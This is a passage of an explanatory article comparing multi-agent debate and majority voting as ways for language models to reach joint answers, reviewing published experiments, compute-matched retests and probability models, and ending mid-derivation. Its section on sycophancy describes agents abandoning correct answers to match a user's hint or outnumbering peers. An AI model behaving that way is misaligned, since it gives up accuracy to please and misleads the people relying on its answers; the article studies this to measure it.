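# Multi-agent debate and majority voting as ways for language models to reach a joint answer

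## How several model answers are combined by voting or by debate

Multi-agent debate and majority voting both combine several language model answers into one. In a majority vote, several copies of a model (or several different models) answer a question separately, and the most common answer wins. In a debate, the copies, called agents, also start by answering separately. They then read each other's answers and reasoning and answer again, often two or three times, before some rule selects the final answer.

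Voting over repeated samples of one model dates from 2022, and debate from 2023. Researchers disagree about which works better. Some argue that debate does once agents have to look for mistakes in each other's reasoning, and that votes are unreliable because agents tend to go along with one another. Others argue that most of the improvement credited to debate comes from having several answers to count, and that the discussion adds little.

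### Why the answers differ, and what a vote does with them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software can pick the most likely token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, a single early word can change the reasoning that follows, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set it to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and drew only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

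In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this randomness in a method they called self-consistency. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled 40 answers per question, and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They assumed that different sound lines of reasoning would lead to the same answer more often than mistaken ones would. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability the model had assigned to it gave 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters, so it doesn't suit essays, which almost never match word for word.

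The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Take five agents and a question with two options, and suppose each agent has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A correct majority needs three, four or five right answers:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 31.7% of the time, so voting makes usually correct agents more accurate and usually wrong agents less accurate. If four agents copy the fifth, who is right 60% of the time, the vote's accuracy stays at 60%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves more generally in *PACE* that imitation moves a vote's accuracy towards that of a single draw.

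For agents with accuracy $p$ above one half, Choi and colleagues prove that a majority of $N$ is right with probability at least $1-\exp(-2N(p-\tfrac12)^2)$. With five agents at 60% accuracy, this guarantees only 9.5%, while the true probability is 68.3%, so the bound is not useful for groups of the size people run in practice. With 100 agents, it guarantees 86%. When there are more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most likely single answer, so 40% against three wrong options at 20% each is enough, given enough voters.

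However, the 60% has to hold for each question, and benchmarks report averages. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so that one agent averages 60%. A majority vote of five agents gets 99.1% on the easy half but 16.3% on the hard half, because voting removes occasional errors and reinforces the ones the model tends to make. Its overall accuracy is 57.7%, slightly worse than one agent's.

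### A debate, step by step

A vote also throws the reasoning away. If one agent in five has spotted the trick in a question, it loses four to one, even where its argument would have convinced the other four. Debate is an attempt to use that argument. The standard procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, who reported higher accuracy from it than from a single agent or a vote:

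1. Every agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. This is round 0, though some papers, theirs included, start the count at 1.
2. A program pastes the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. All agents revise at the same time, each working from the previous round's text, so no agent reacts to a revision still under way.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
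5. A decision rule turns the last answers into one output.

One of their worked examples has a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Working alone, the first agent made algebra mistakes, started guessing and answered 225 gems. The second agent correctly calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but used a wrong formula for the emeralds and got a total of 560. After one more exchange, it accepted 595. Its last message mostly reports agreement with the other agent and repeats that agent's numbers, so a reader can't tell whether it followed the argument or just adopted the other agent's answer.

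In step 2, Du and colleagues asked each agent to update its response based on the others' opinions, and Choi and colleagues asked agents to use the opinions "carefully as additional advice". Neither prompt includes an instruction to look for a specific error. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. They also found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

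In symbols, Choi and colleagues write agent $i$'s answer to question $x$ in round $t$ as

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is one round of debate and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agents whose previous answers agent $i$ sees, itself included. An independent vote is the case with no rounds at all. The layout of a debate is the choice of $\mathcal{N}(i)$.

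In the all-to-all layout, every agent reads every other agent's answers, so the prompts grow quickly. Sparse layouts remove some of these links. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) put six agents in a ring where each reads only its two neighbours, which keeps 6 of the 15 possible links. They reused the same round-0 answers in every layout, so that differences in the results would come from the discussion and not from luck in the first answers. On algebra problems with GPT-3.5, the ring scored 66.0% against 64.0% for all-to-all and used 41.5% fewer input tokens. The accuracy difference means little with 100 questions and error margins of about two points, but the token saving is real. Later systems choose or prune links according to how useful a peer seems, and *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) raises the fair question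 of whether randomly chosen peers would do just as well.

Judge-led debates give one agent a special role. In the centralised version that Choi and colleagues tested, a central agent reads all the answers and writes the updated response each round. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) combines a judge with assigned sides. One agent argues the affirmative and the other's prompt states that it disagrees, whereas agents in open discussion may defend or drop any answer. The two take turns speaking and read the whole debate so far. After each round, the judge decides whether the correct solution has emerged. If the debate reaches its limit without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

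Liang and colleagues illustrate debate with assigned sides using a puzzle that asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. A model answering in a single pass divides the circumferences and gets 3. In the debate, the negative side pointed out that the trip around the big circle adds another turn, which makes 4, and the judge agreed. Assigning sides guarantees an objection even when the first answer is right, so the outcome depends heavily on the judge. Liang and colleagues found that their judges tended to favor the side running on the same model as the judge.

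Researchers studying AI oversight use debate for a different purpose. The debaters try to persuade a judge, and the debate is meant to help the judge assess answers it may be unable to produce or check alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this purpose from that of reaching a joint answer.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) sorts most decision rules for step 5 into majority vote, judge and consensus, where consensus means that no agent objects to the proposed answer. Nearly all systems also cap the number of rounds so that a deadlocked debate ends. A majority vote after a debate is counted the same way as an independent vote, but the 68.3% calculation no longer applies because the agents have read each other's responses and their errors may have become linked.

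Whether a round of discussion helps comes down, in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's accounting, to two rates. Let $p$ be the agents' average accuracy, $a$ the chance that a wrong agent turns right during the round, and $b$ the chance that a right agent turns wrong. Average accuracy then changes by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

which is positive only while $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$. Say 30% of wrong agents come right and 10% of right agents go wrong. Agents who start at 60% gain six points. Agents who start at 80% lose two, because so many more of them had something to lose. Choi and colleagues use a different model of belief updating, in which the gains and losses cancel on average. The weak spot in the two-rate version is that it holds $a$ and $b$ fixed however many peers are right, when the whole worry about debate is that agents respond to numbers.

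### Sycophancy and conformity

Sycophancy means agreeing with someone without an adequate reason, at the cost of accuracy. A model can be sycophantic towards the user, by endorsing what the user seems to believe when it would otherwise have answered differently, or towards another agent in a debate. Conformity is the tendency to move towards the answer most others gave, whatever the cause and whether or not that answer is right. Counting the agents that switch to the majority therefore measures conformity, and calling the switches sycophantic requires a further argument about why the agents switched.

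The distinction matters because following the majority is often sensible and need not involve flattery. In the earlier example, five agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question. Suppose one answers A, then reads that the other four answered B. If all five worked independently, the odds favour B by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4 to 1. B therefore has a 77% probability of being right, and the agent should switch.

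If all five agents reason this way, they all adopt the majority answer from round 0. That answer is right 68.3% of the time, so the debate is exactly as accurate as a vote taken before it began. Their agreement in round 1 adds no new evidence, and an agent that treats the five matching answers as independent confirmations becomes more certain without good reason.

Choi and colleagues found some evidence that following the majority can help in practice. They changed an all-to-all debate so that each agent adopted the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answered afresh. Average accuracy in two-round debates rose from 73.3% to 76.3% across seven benchmarks with the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

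Two other behaviors can be mistaken for sycophancy. A model may change its answer only because it was asked again, which it might have done with no other agent present. Qian describes work by Hao and colleagues (2026) that separates this effect from sycophancy by comparing agents that only reflect on their own answer with agents that see their peers' positions or full reasoning. An agent may also sound agreeable without changing its answer. Qian had committees of two or three recent models discuss 50 opinion questions. When the models were told to be friendly, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% when they were told to be hostile. Yet across all the committees, members ended on the option they had started with in at least 92% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't measure accuracy, but it gives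 a good reason to measure sycophancy by how answers change rather than by how polite the transcript sounds.

Sycophancy can get into a joint answer at three places.

- The user's wording, before round 0. If the question comes with "I think it's B", every agent reads that sentence before it answers.
- The exchange between agents, where an agent can drop a correct answer because another agent sounds sure of itself or because it is outnumbered.
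- The final vote. A program that merely counts the last answers adds no sycophancy of its own. But some systems ask agents to cast a fresh ballot after seeing who proposed what, or let a judge model read the transcript, and then an agent or judge can defer to the loudest side one last time. In practice this is hard to tell apart from deference that happened earlier, in the exchange.

In an independent vote, agents cannot be sycophantic to each other because they don't see each other's answers. The user's wording can still mislead them, and voting makes this effect worse. If a misleading hint lowers each agent's accuracy from 60% to 40%, the accuracy of a five-agent majority vote falls from 68.3% to 31.7%. That is a drop of almost 37 points, compared with 20 for each agent, and adding more agents would make it larger.

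### What a fair comparison needs

A debate in which five agents each answer three times takes 15 model calls. Comparing it with a single answer from one agent can't show whether any improvement comes from the discussion or from the 14 extra calls. A fair test compares debate with majority voting on the same questions, using the same models and the same number of calls or tokens.

Calls and tokens give different exchange rates, because debating agents have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent samples one debate would pay for. With $K$ agents answering $T$ times each (round 0 included) and reading only their peers' latest messages, the number is

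$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. For five agents and three passes that comes to $15 + 40r$. If prompt and answer are equally long, the debate costs as much as 35 samples. In his own test, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated multiple-choice exam questions at a cost of 19,571 tokens per question, or about 22 independent samples. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives a comparison of another kind: across three small models and two benchmarks, debate used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction in isolation, where agents revise without reading anyone else.

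It is hard to give a debate and a vote exactly equal compute, but knowing which used more is often enough to interpret the result. Discussion can be credited with a gain only if the debate beats a vote that used at least as much compute. If a vote does as well with no more compute, that is enough to reject the claimed gain. One useful baseline is a vote over the debate's own round-0 answers, which always uses less compute than the full debate. The later rounds have added nothing if the debate fails to beat this baseline, but even when it succeeds, the improvement may come from the extra compute rather than the discussion.

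Debate can look much better than it is when it is compared with a weak baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine published studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 comparisons in which the system beat a single greedy answer and the study also reported a vote or some other sampled baseline. In 53 of the 123, the system did not beat that second baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the greedy answer were small enough to be noise, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion does not generalise to the literature as a whole.

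*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) uses a simple equal-budget design, comparing three agents that answer over three rounds with nine independent samples from the same model. Across 23 models, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and by 6.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but it had no advantage over the nine samples. The design equalises calls but gives debate more tokens, since later rounds reread a growing transcript. This imbalance favours debate, which makes the null result more convincing. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) equalises tokens instead. At six budgets from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, the gap between debate and self-consistency ranged from 0.4 points in favour of voting to 0.7 in favour of debate, and was always smaller than its margin of error. Both methods scored around 94%, which leaves little room for either to pull ahead.

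In all of these tests, every agent gets the same question and no private information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such agents can't add any information about the answer beyond what the prompt already contained. Discussion can still apply more computation to the question, but so can a bigger vote. When each agent holds a different piece of the evidence, however, a vote can't combine the pieces. He tested this case with a four-option task in which the clues given to every agent pointed to a wrong answer and the clues split among them pointed to the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, and a vote using nearly the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. Debate clearly beat voting but did worse than guessing, which would score 25%. Debates in which the program replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions scored 24.8%, and a single agent given all the clues scored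 92.5%.

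## The 2023 debate experiments and their retest at equal cost

Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote when they introduced the method in 2023, but the vote counted three answers while each debate generated six. They used three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT, as agents. Each agent answered once alone and again after reading the other two agents' answers. The procedure was the same for every task, and the prompts had no worked examples.

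The six tasks covered reasoning and factual knowledge. For reasoning, the agents evaluated arithmetic expressions such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, solved GSM8K problems, and suggested the next move in a game between chess grandmasters, with a chess engine scoring the suggested move. For factual knowledge, they wrote short biographies of computer scientists, answered MMLU questions, and named legal chess moves. In the table below, self-reflection means that one agent criticises its own answer and tries again.

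| Task | Single answer | Self-reflection | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Chess move quality (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate came first on all six tasks. On GSM8K, its lead over the vote was only four problems out of 100, with error margins of 3.5 and 3.9 points, so the two methods may be equally good there. The arithmetic lead of almost 13 points is well outside the margins and is the best evidence in the paper that discussion helps, though the three extra calls could explain part of that lead.

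The last three rows have no vote because Du and colleagues considered the individual responses hard to compare. That's fair for biographies, but MMLU answers are single letters, which a program could easily have counted. Without a vote for comparison, the seven-point gain over a single answer on MMLU may come entirely from having several answers rather than from debate.

They also found that arithmetic scores kept rising as they added agents. Adding rounds also raised scores, up to the fourth round. On MMLU, telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the score from 71.1% to 74.2%.

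### An answer that nobody gave at first

A vote can only return an answer that at least one agent gave. Du and colleagues reported many cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one. If this happens often, debate can produce correct answers that a vote on the same first answers can't.

One of their examples is a debate between ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about a word problem. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of it, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The correct answer is 160 minutes: 40 for the lost part, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file. ChatGPT first counted the 40 and the 20 correctly but then added only 60 minutes for the remaining 120 GB, and got 120. Bard correctly calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes, but it treated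 40% as 40 GB and also got the wrong total. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT kept its 40 and 20 minutes, used 100 minutes for the full download, and got 160.

Here the text of the two wrong answers contained all the parts of the right one. But ChatGPT might also have found its mistake on a second attempt without Bard. Du and colleagues give examples of these recoveries but don't count them, so it's hard to know how much they contributed to the scores above.

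Du and colleagues also observed that when all the copies of a model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very difficult to persuade any of them to change it. Debate therefore seems most likely to recover the right answer when the agents make different mistakes, as ChatGPT and Bard did. When they all make the same mistake, a vote fails, and debate probably fails too. Du and colleagues did see agents settle on a wrong answer and confidently describe it as correct.

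### Opposing sides and a judge

The other influential debate paper of May 2023, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, criticized self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own work. Liang and colleagues argued that once a model is confident in an answer, even a wrong one, it can't produce new ideas this way. They called this "degeneration of thought". Their remedy was to have one agent argue against another in front of a judge.

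To demonstrate the problem, they ran models through five rounds of either self-reflection or debate and marked by hand whether each response disagreed with the one before. Models rarely disagreed with themselves during self-reflection. Debate produced more disagreement, but some of the increase must come from the negative side's prompt, which states that this side disagrees. Human evaluators also found fewer misreadings of ambiguous sentences after debate (24.8%) than after self-reflection (29.0%), which is a more useful result.

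Liang and colleagues also collected 200 arithmetic trick questions. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down at 3 m/s. Her average speed is 1.5 m/s because she spends more time going up, but the tempting answer is 2 m/s. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% of the questions right when it answered directly and 28.0% when it reasoned step by step. Self-reflection scored 27.5%, self-consistency 29.5% and debate 37.0%. GPT-4, a stronger model, got 51.0% on its own.

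Debate beat self-consistency by 15 questions, partly because of which questions were chosen. GPT-3.5-Turbo's first answer was wrong about three times in four, so the negative side, which was told to disagree, was usually right to do so. The judge also favored the negative side in one set of 200 debates between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing it 104 times and the affirmative side 87 times, with nine ties. Self-consistency relies on voting, which tends to reinforce a mistake that a model usually makes. Liang and colleagues also report using temperature 0 in their experiments. If they used it for self-consistency, the samples would have been nearly identical, leaving little to vote on.

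Their translation results are harder to dismiss. The test sentences have a literal reading that common sense rules out. For example, one Chinese phrase for destroying an enemy division literally means eating it up. On sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's translations 3.14 out of 5 when it worked alone, 3.43 after self-reflection and 3.78 after debate. GPT-4 alone scored 3.41, and there is no majority-vote score for comparison.

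More conflict didn't always help. An instruction to disagree on every point produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, but a milder instruction gave better translations. Most debates ended after one round, and translations got worse when Liang and colleagues forced the agents to continue.

### Five methods, nine benchmarks and four models

Both papers used small or specially chosen tests and made only limited comparisons with voting. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, since retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They ran five debate methods on nine standard benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

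Two of the methods were the open debate of Du and colleagues and the judged debate of Liang and colleagues. In Exchange-of-Thought, three agents with different personalities see each other's answers and a measure of confidence, and stop once they agree. In ChatEval, agents playing a member of the public, a critic and a scientist speak in turn. In AgentVerse, one agent recruits experts for the question, a solver and several critics work on it, and an evaluator decides whether they need another round.

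Zhang and colleagues adjusted the number of rounds so that each debate method made about six model calls per question, enough for three agents to answer twice. They compared debate with three baselines: a direct answer, a single answer after the instruction "Let's think step by step" (chain of thought), and self-consistency. They also ran self-consistency with increasing numbers of samples to compare it with debate at similar token counts. Chain of thought takes one call, so debate made about six times as many calls and should have beaten it easily.

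No debate method beat step-by-step reasoning in more than 20% of the 36 pairings of four models with nine benchmarks. Four methods won in about 15% of them, and the judged debate never won. A win had to be statistically significant over three runs, so the remaining results include many ties as well as losses.

These are some of GPT-4o-mini's scores, in percent. The last column averages the seven benchmarks whose answers a program can count, which excludes programming.

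| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| Single answer, step by step | 80.7 | 62.8 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 79.0 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 95.7 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| Open debate | 74.7 | 62.8 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 77.7 |
| Open debate, step by step | 84.1 | 65.3 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 80.5 |
| Judged debate | 75.5 | 60.5 | 90.9 | 51.9 | 71.3 |

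In Zhang and colleagues' table, open debate with this model beat step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K and MATH and tied it on MMLU-Pro, although they write that it lost on all nine benchmarks.

The bigger problem is that the main comparison put open debate at a disadvantage, because its agents had no instruction to reason step by step, whereas two of the three baselines did. On MMLU, that instruction alone raised a single agent's accuracy from 65.3% to 80.7%. Debate among agents without it reached 74.7%, so the discussion and extra answers helped, but less than the instruction did. In the original GSM8K experiments, Du and colleagues told their agents to explain their reasoning.

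When Zhang and colleagues added the step-by-step instruction to open debate, its average with GPT-4o-mini rose to 80.5%, practically the same as that of self-consistency, which uses a majority vote. The missing instruction can't explain all the poor results, because Exchange-of-Thought, AgentVerse and the judged debate already included step-by-step reasoning and still rarely beat a single agent.

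Results for the other models are uneven. Counting even small leads, self-consistency scored higher than open debate in 21 of 28 pairs of model and benchmark. Six of the seven exceptions came from Llama 3.1 70B, where open debate averaged 73.7% and self-consistency 72.1%. Part of that lead looks like an error. On GSM8K, the 70B model scored 92.1% with a single step-by-step answer but only 83.2% with self-consistency, and a majority vote over such answers shouldn't normally score nine points below a single one. The program may have misread some answers. Without GSM8K, debate's lead shrinks to about one point.

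Some of the results against debate look equally suspect. AgentVerse with the 8B Llama model scored 13.3% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the small model couldn't follow the system's instructions or answer format, so it is weak evidence about whether discussion helps.

### Why more discussion rarely helped

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether longer or larger debates would do better, increasing open debate from two rounds to four and from three agents to nine. With more rounds, open debate stayed ahead of step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K, but on MMLU and the programming benchmark HumanEval, it generally remained behind with either change. Exchange-of-Thought overtook step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K with enough agents. Self-consistency improved more steadily with extra tokens than any of the debate methods.

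They then counted how many of a single agent's direct answers each method corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong. ChatEval, AgentVerse and the judged debate made many changes of both kinds, while open debate and Exchange-of-Thought made fewer of both. This is the trade-off in the two-rate formula from the previous section.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' transcripts, three agents were asked what a person having fun feels, and first answered pleasure, laughter and pleasure. In the next round, all three switched to the other answer, which changed the majority from pleasure to laughter. Each gave reasons for finding the other answer attractive too, but none pointed to a mistake in its own. A single transcript can't show how common this is, as Zhang and colleagues admit, but it fits their complaint that agents react to whether their answers match and pay too little attention to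 the reasoning. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* instead attributes debate's failures to incentives, both in debates that make agents compete and in those that push them to agree.

### Mixing different models

Zhang and colleagues thought debate might work better if the agents were less alike. Each time an agent responded, they chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random, with equal probability, and left the rest of the method unchanged. Across all nine benchmarks, open debate averaged 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini alone, 69.9% with Llama alone and 76.7% with the mixture.

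They describe this as a 6.4% improvement, measured against the average of the two single-model debates. The mixed debate beat the better of the two by 2.4 percentage points. They also report a 5.8% advantage over step-by-step reasoning, again measured against the average of both models. GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step on its own scored about 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debate, with far fewer calls.

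For the more elaborate methods, the case for mixing is weaker still. ChatEval gained 0.3 points over its GPT-4o-mini version, and AgentVerse lost 1.7.

Combining the mixture with step-by-step prompts gave a stronger result. On the seven countable benchmarks, open debate averaged 82.1%, compared with 80.5% for the same debate using only GPT-4o-mini. On MMLU it reached 87.3%, while self-consistency scored 82.1% with GPT-4o-mini and 83.7% with Llama. Since the mixture beat self-consistency with either model, access to the stronger model can't fully explain the gain. The models must have been right on different questions. In their main mixed experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from questions that only one of the two single-model debates had solved.

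But voting can also benefit from those differences. Suppose GPT-4o-mini answers a four-option question correctly 80% of the time and Llama only 10%. With three independent answers from each, the right option receives 2.7 of the six votes on average. If the wrong votes are spread evenly, each wrong option gets 1.1, so the right one usually wins without debate. If Llama's wrong votes all go to the same option, the vote is nearly tied, and debate might change the result.

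Zhang and colleagues didn't test a vote over independent answers from both models, so their experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of mixing models. An earlier test by Du and colleagues has the same limitation. On 20 GSM8K problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14 and a debate between them solved 17. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between only two answers, so a fair comparison would need several answers from each model.

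Tillmann also notes that using different model families is the main source of improvement in some papers, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues write in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that ordinary debate lacks diverse initial viewpoints and well-calibrated confidence. However, more varied first answers would also help a vote. Debate between different models can also lower accuracy, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports cases where it did so even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

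### Which 2023 conclusions survive

Debate usually beats a direct answer from one agent. When Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods with GPT-4o-mini, debate did better in 34 of the 45 combinations of method and benchmark. This is probably why debate looked promising in early papers that used a direct answer as their main baseline.

The retest doesn't support the claim that debate generally beats voting. At best, open debate with good prompts tied with voting and had a small, doubtful lead with one Llama model. The large arithmetic gain that Du and colleagues reported is still unexplained because the retest didn't include that task. It also omitted their chess and biography tests. Their finding that more agents and more rounds improve accuracy holds on some maths problems but isn't a general rule.

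Judged debate did worst on ordinary benchmarks, where the first answer is often right and an agent told to disagree has to argue against it. But Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the trick questions or the translations, and they note that the trick-question set was not fully public. The advantage that Liang and colleagues found may therefore be real for questions that reliably mislead a model at first, though it is hard to know in advance which questions those are.

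The retest also does not show how often debate finds an answer that no agent gave at first. Zhang and colleagues counted corrections by comparing debate's answer with a separate direct answer from one agent, so some of the corrected questions may have been solved by a debater in round 0. A test of this effect would use only the questions on which every first answer was wrong, and compare agents that read each other's answers with agents that try again alone.

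## Five agents voting compared with five agents debating

Zhang and colleagues did not retest arithmetic, the task on which debate had most clearly beaten voting in 2023. Choi and colleagues tested it, and voting won by a wide margin. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a vote of five agents got 99 of 100 expressions right, while the best of nine debates got 84.

Five copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, first answered independently (round 0), then debated for two, three or five rounds in an all-to-all, sparse or centralised layout. Each debate ended in a majority vote. The baseline was a vote over five round-0 answers. It takes 5 model calls, compared with 15 for a two-round all-to-all debate.

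A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best debate and 76.9% for the independent vote. The Llama figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The best debate was all-to-all for Qwen and sparse for Llama. Both had two rounds, and longer debates in the same layouts scored lower. Centralised debate did worse than a single agent with both models. Six of the nine Qwen debates had a lower average than the single agent, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beat a single agent.

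The Qwen results differ a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Single agent (%) | All-to-all, two rounds (%) | Best of nine debates (%) | Independent vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
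| HellaSwag (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 48.7 |

Professional medicine and formal logic are parts of MMLU. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in HH-RLHF it chooses which of two texts people judged more helpful and harmless.

With Qwen, the vote leads overall only because of the two maths benchmarks. On the other five, the two-round all-to-all debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. I think debate's wins there are weak evidence, because its lead in professional medicine is six questions and picking the best of nine debates favours debate. The two-round debate's formal logic score is also uncertain, as it is 55.6% in one of the paper's tables and 52.4% in another. The lower score would put the debate behind the vote on formal logic and reduce its overall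 average to 73.3%. With Llama, the vote won five of the seven benchmarks even against the best of the nine debates.

Voting has an advantage when answers are numbers, because wrong numbers rarely match. If no two wrong answers are the same, two correct answers out of five are enough to win. Five independent agents that are each right 81.4% of the time will include at least two correct ones 99.5% of the time, close to the 99% that Qwen scored on arithmetic. On a multiple-choice question, several agents can easily pick the same wrong letter.

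### Larger models, assigned roles and summaries

Choi and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in other settings. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, while on HellaSwag the two tied at 86.7%. Results were similar with three GPT-4 agents. The vote led by one point on arithmetic, debate led by 0.7 points on CommonsenseQA, and the two tied on HellaSwag.

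They also gave the Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles. A team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% on GSM8K by voting and at most 89.0% by debating. On professional medicine, a team with a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% by debating, a difference of five questions. All these agents ran on the same model, so the test is weak evidence about groups built from different models.

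In the last extension, the agents summarised 30 news articles. A program can't count votes among summaries, so the researchers took the best agent in each round and measured how many words its summaries shared with reference summaries. The score rose from 27.6 for the best single agent to 28.3 after three rounds, and a second measure, based on longer matching sequences, hardly changed. The test is too small to support a conclusion about open-ended writing.

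A more important check concerned how the program reads the answers. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in curly brackets in a fixed format. With this format, Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.0% on GSM8K by voting and 88.7% by debating. With the answer-reading method that Du and colleagues had used, voting fell to 67.0% and debate to 75.3%, which put debate ahead. The old method marked some correct answers as wrong because it couldn't find them in the text. Debate may have lost fewer points because agents copied each other's formatting, though the experiment doesn't test this. The same effect may also explain part of the arithmetic gain in the 2023 paper.

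Errors in reading the agents' answers may remain even with the new format. A single Qwen2.5-32B agent scored 75.7% on GSM8K, while the much smaller 7B model scored 87.1%. Bigger models don't normally do worse at grade-school maths, so the 32B model probably hit the 512-token limit before finishing some answers or wrote them in the wrong format.

### A model in which agents count answers

To explain why discussion added so little, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of a debate. Each agent has a number, or count, for every possible answer. The bigger an answer's share of the total, the more likely the agent is to give it, and the bigger the total, the harder the agent is to sway. Formally, the counts $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(K)}$ for $K$ options define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws one set of probabilities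 from it and then draws an answer from that set. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of answer $k$ is

$$\frac{\alpha^{(k)}}{\alpha^{(1)} + \dots + \alpha^{(K)}}$$

The agent reads the previous round's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it. This is the standard Bayesian update for this distribution if the agent treats each answer as an independent observation.

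Let answer 1 be correct, let $A$ be the agent's total count, and let $p$ be its current belief in the correct answer, so that $\alpha^{(1)} = pA$. The agent reads $N$ answers. If each is correct with probability $p$, it expects to read $Np$ correct ones, and its expected new belief is

$$\frac{pA + Np}{A + N} = p$$

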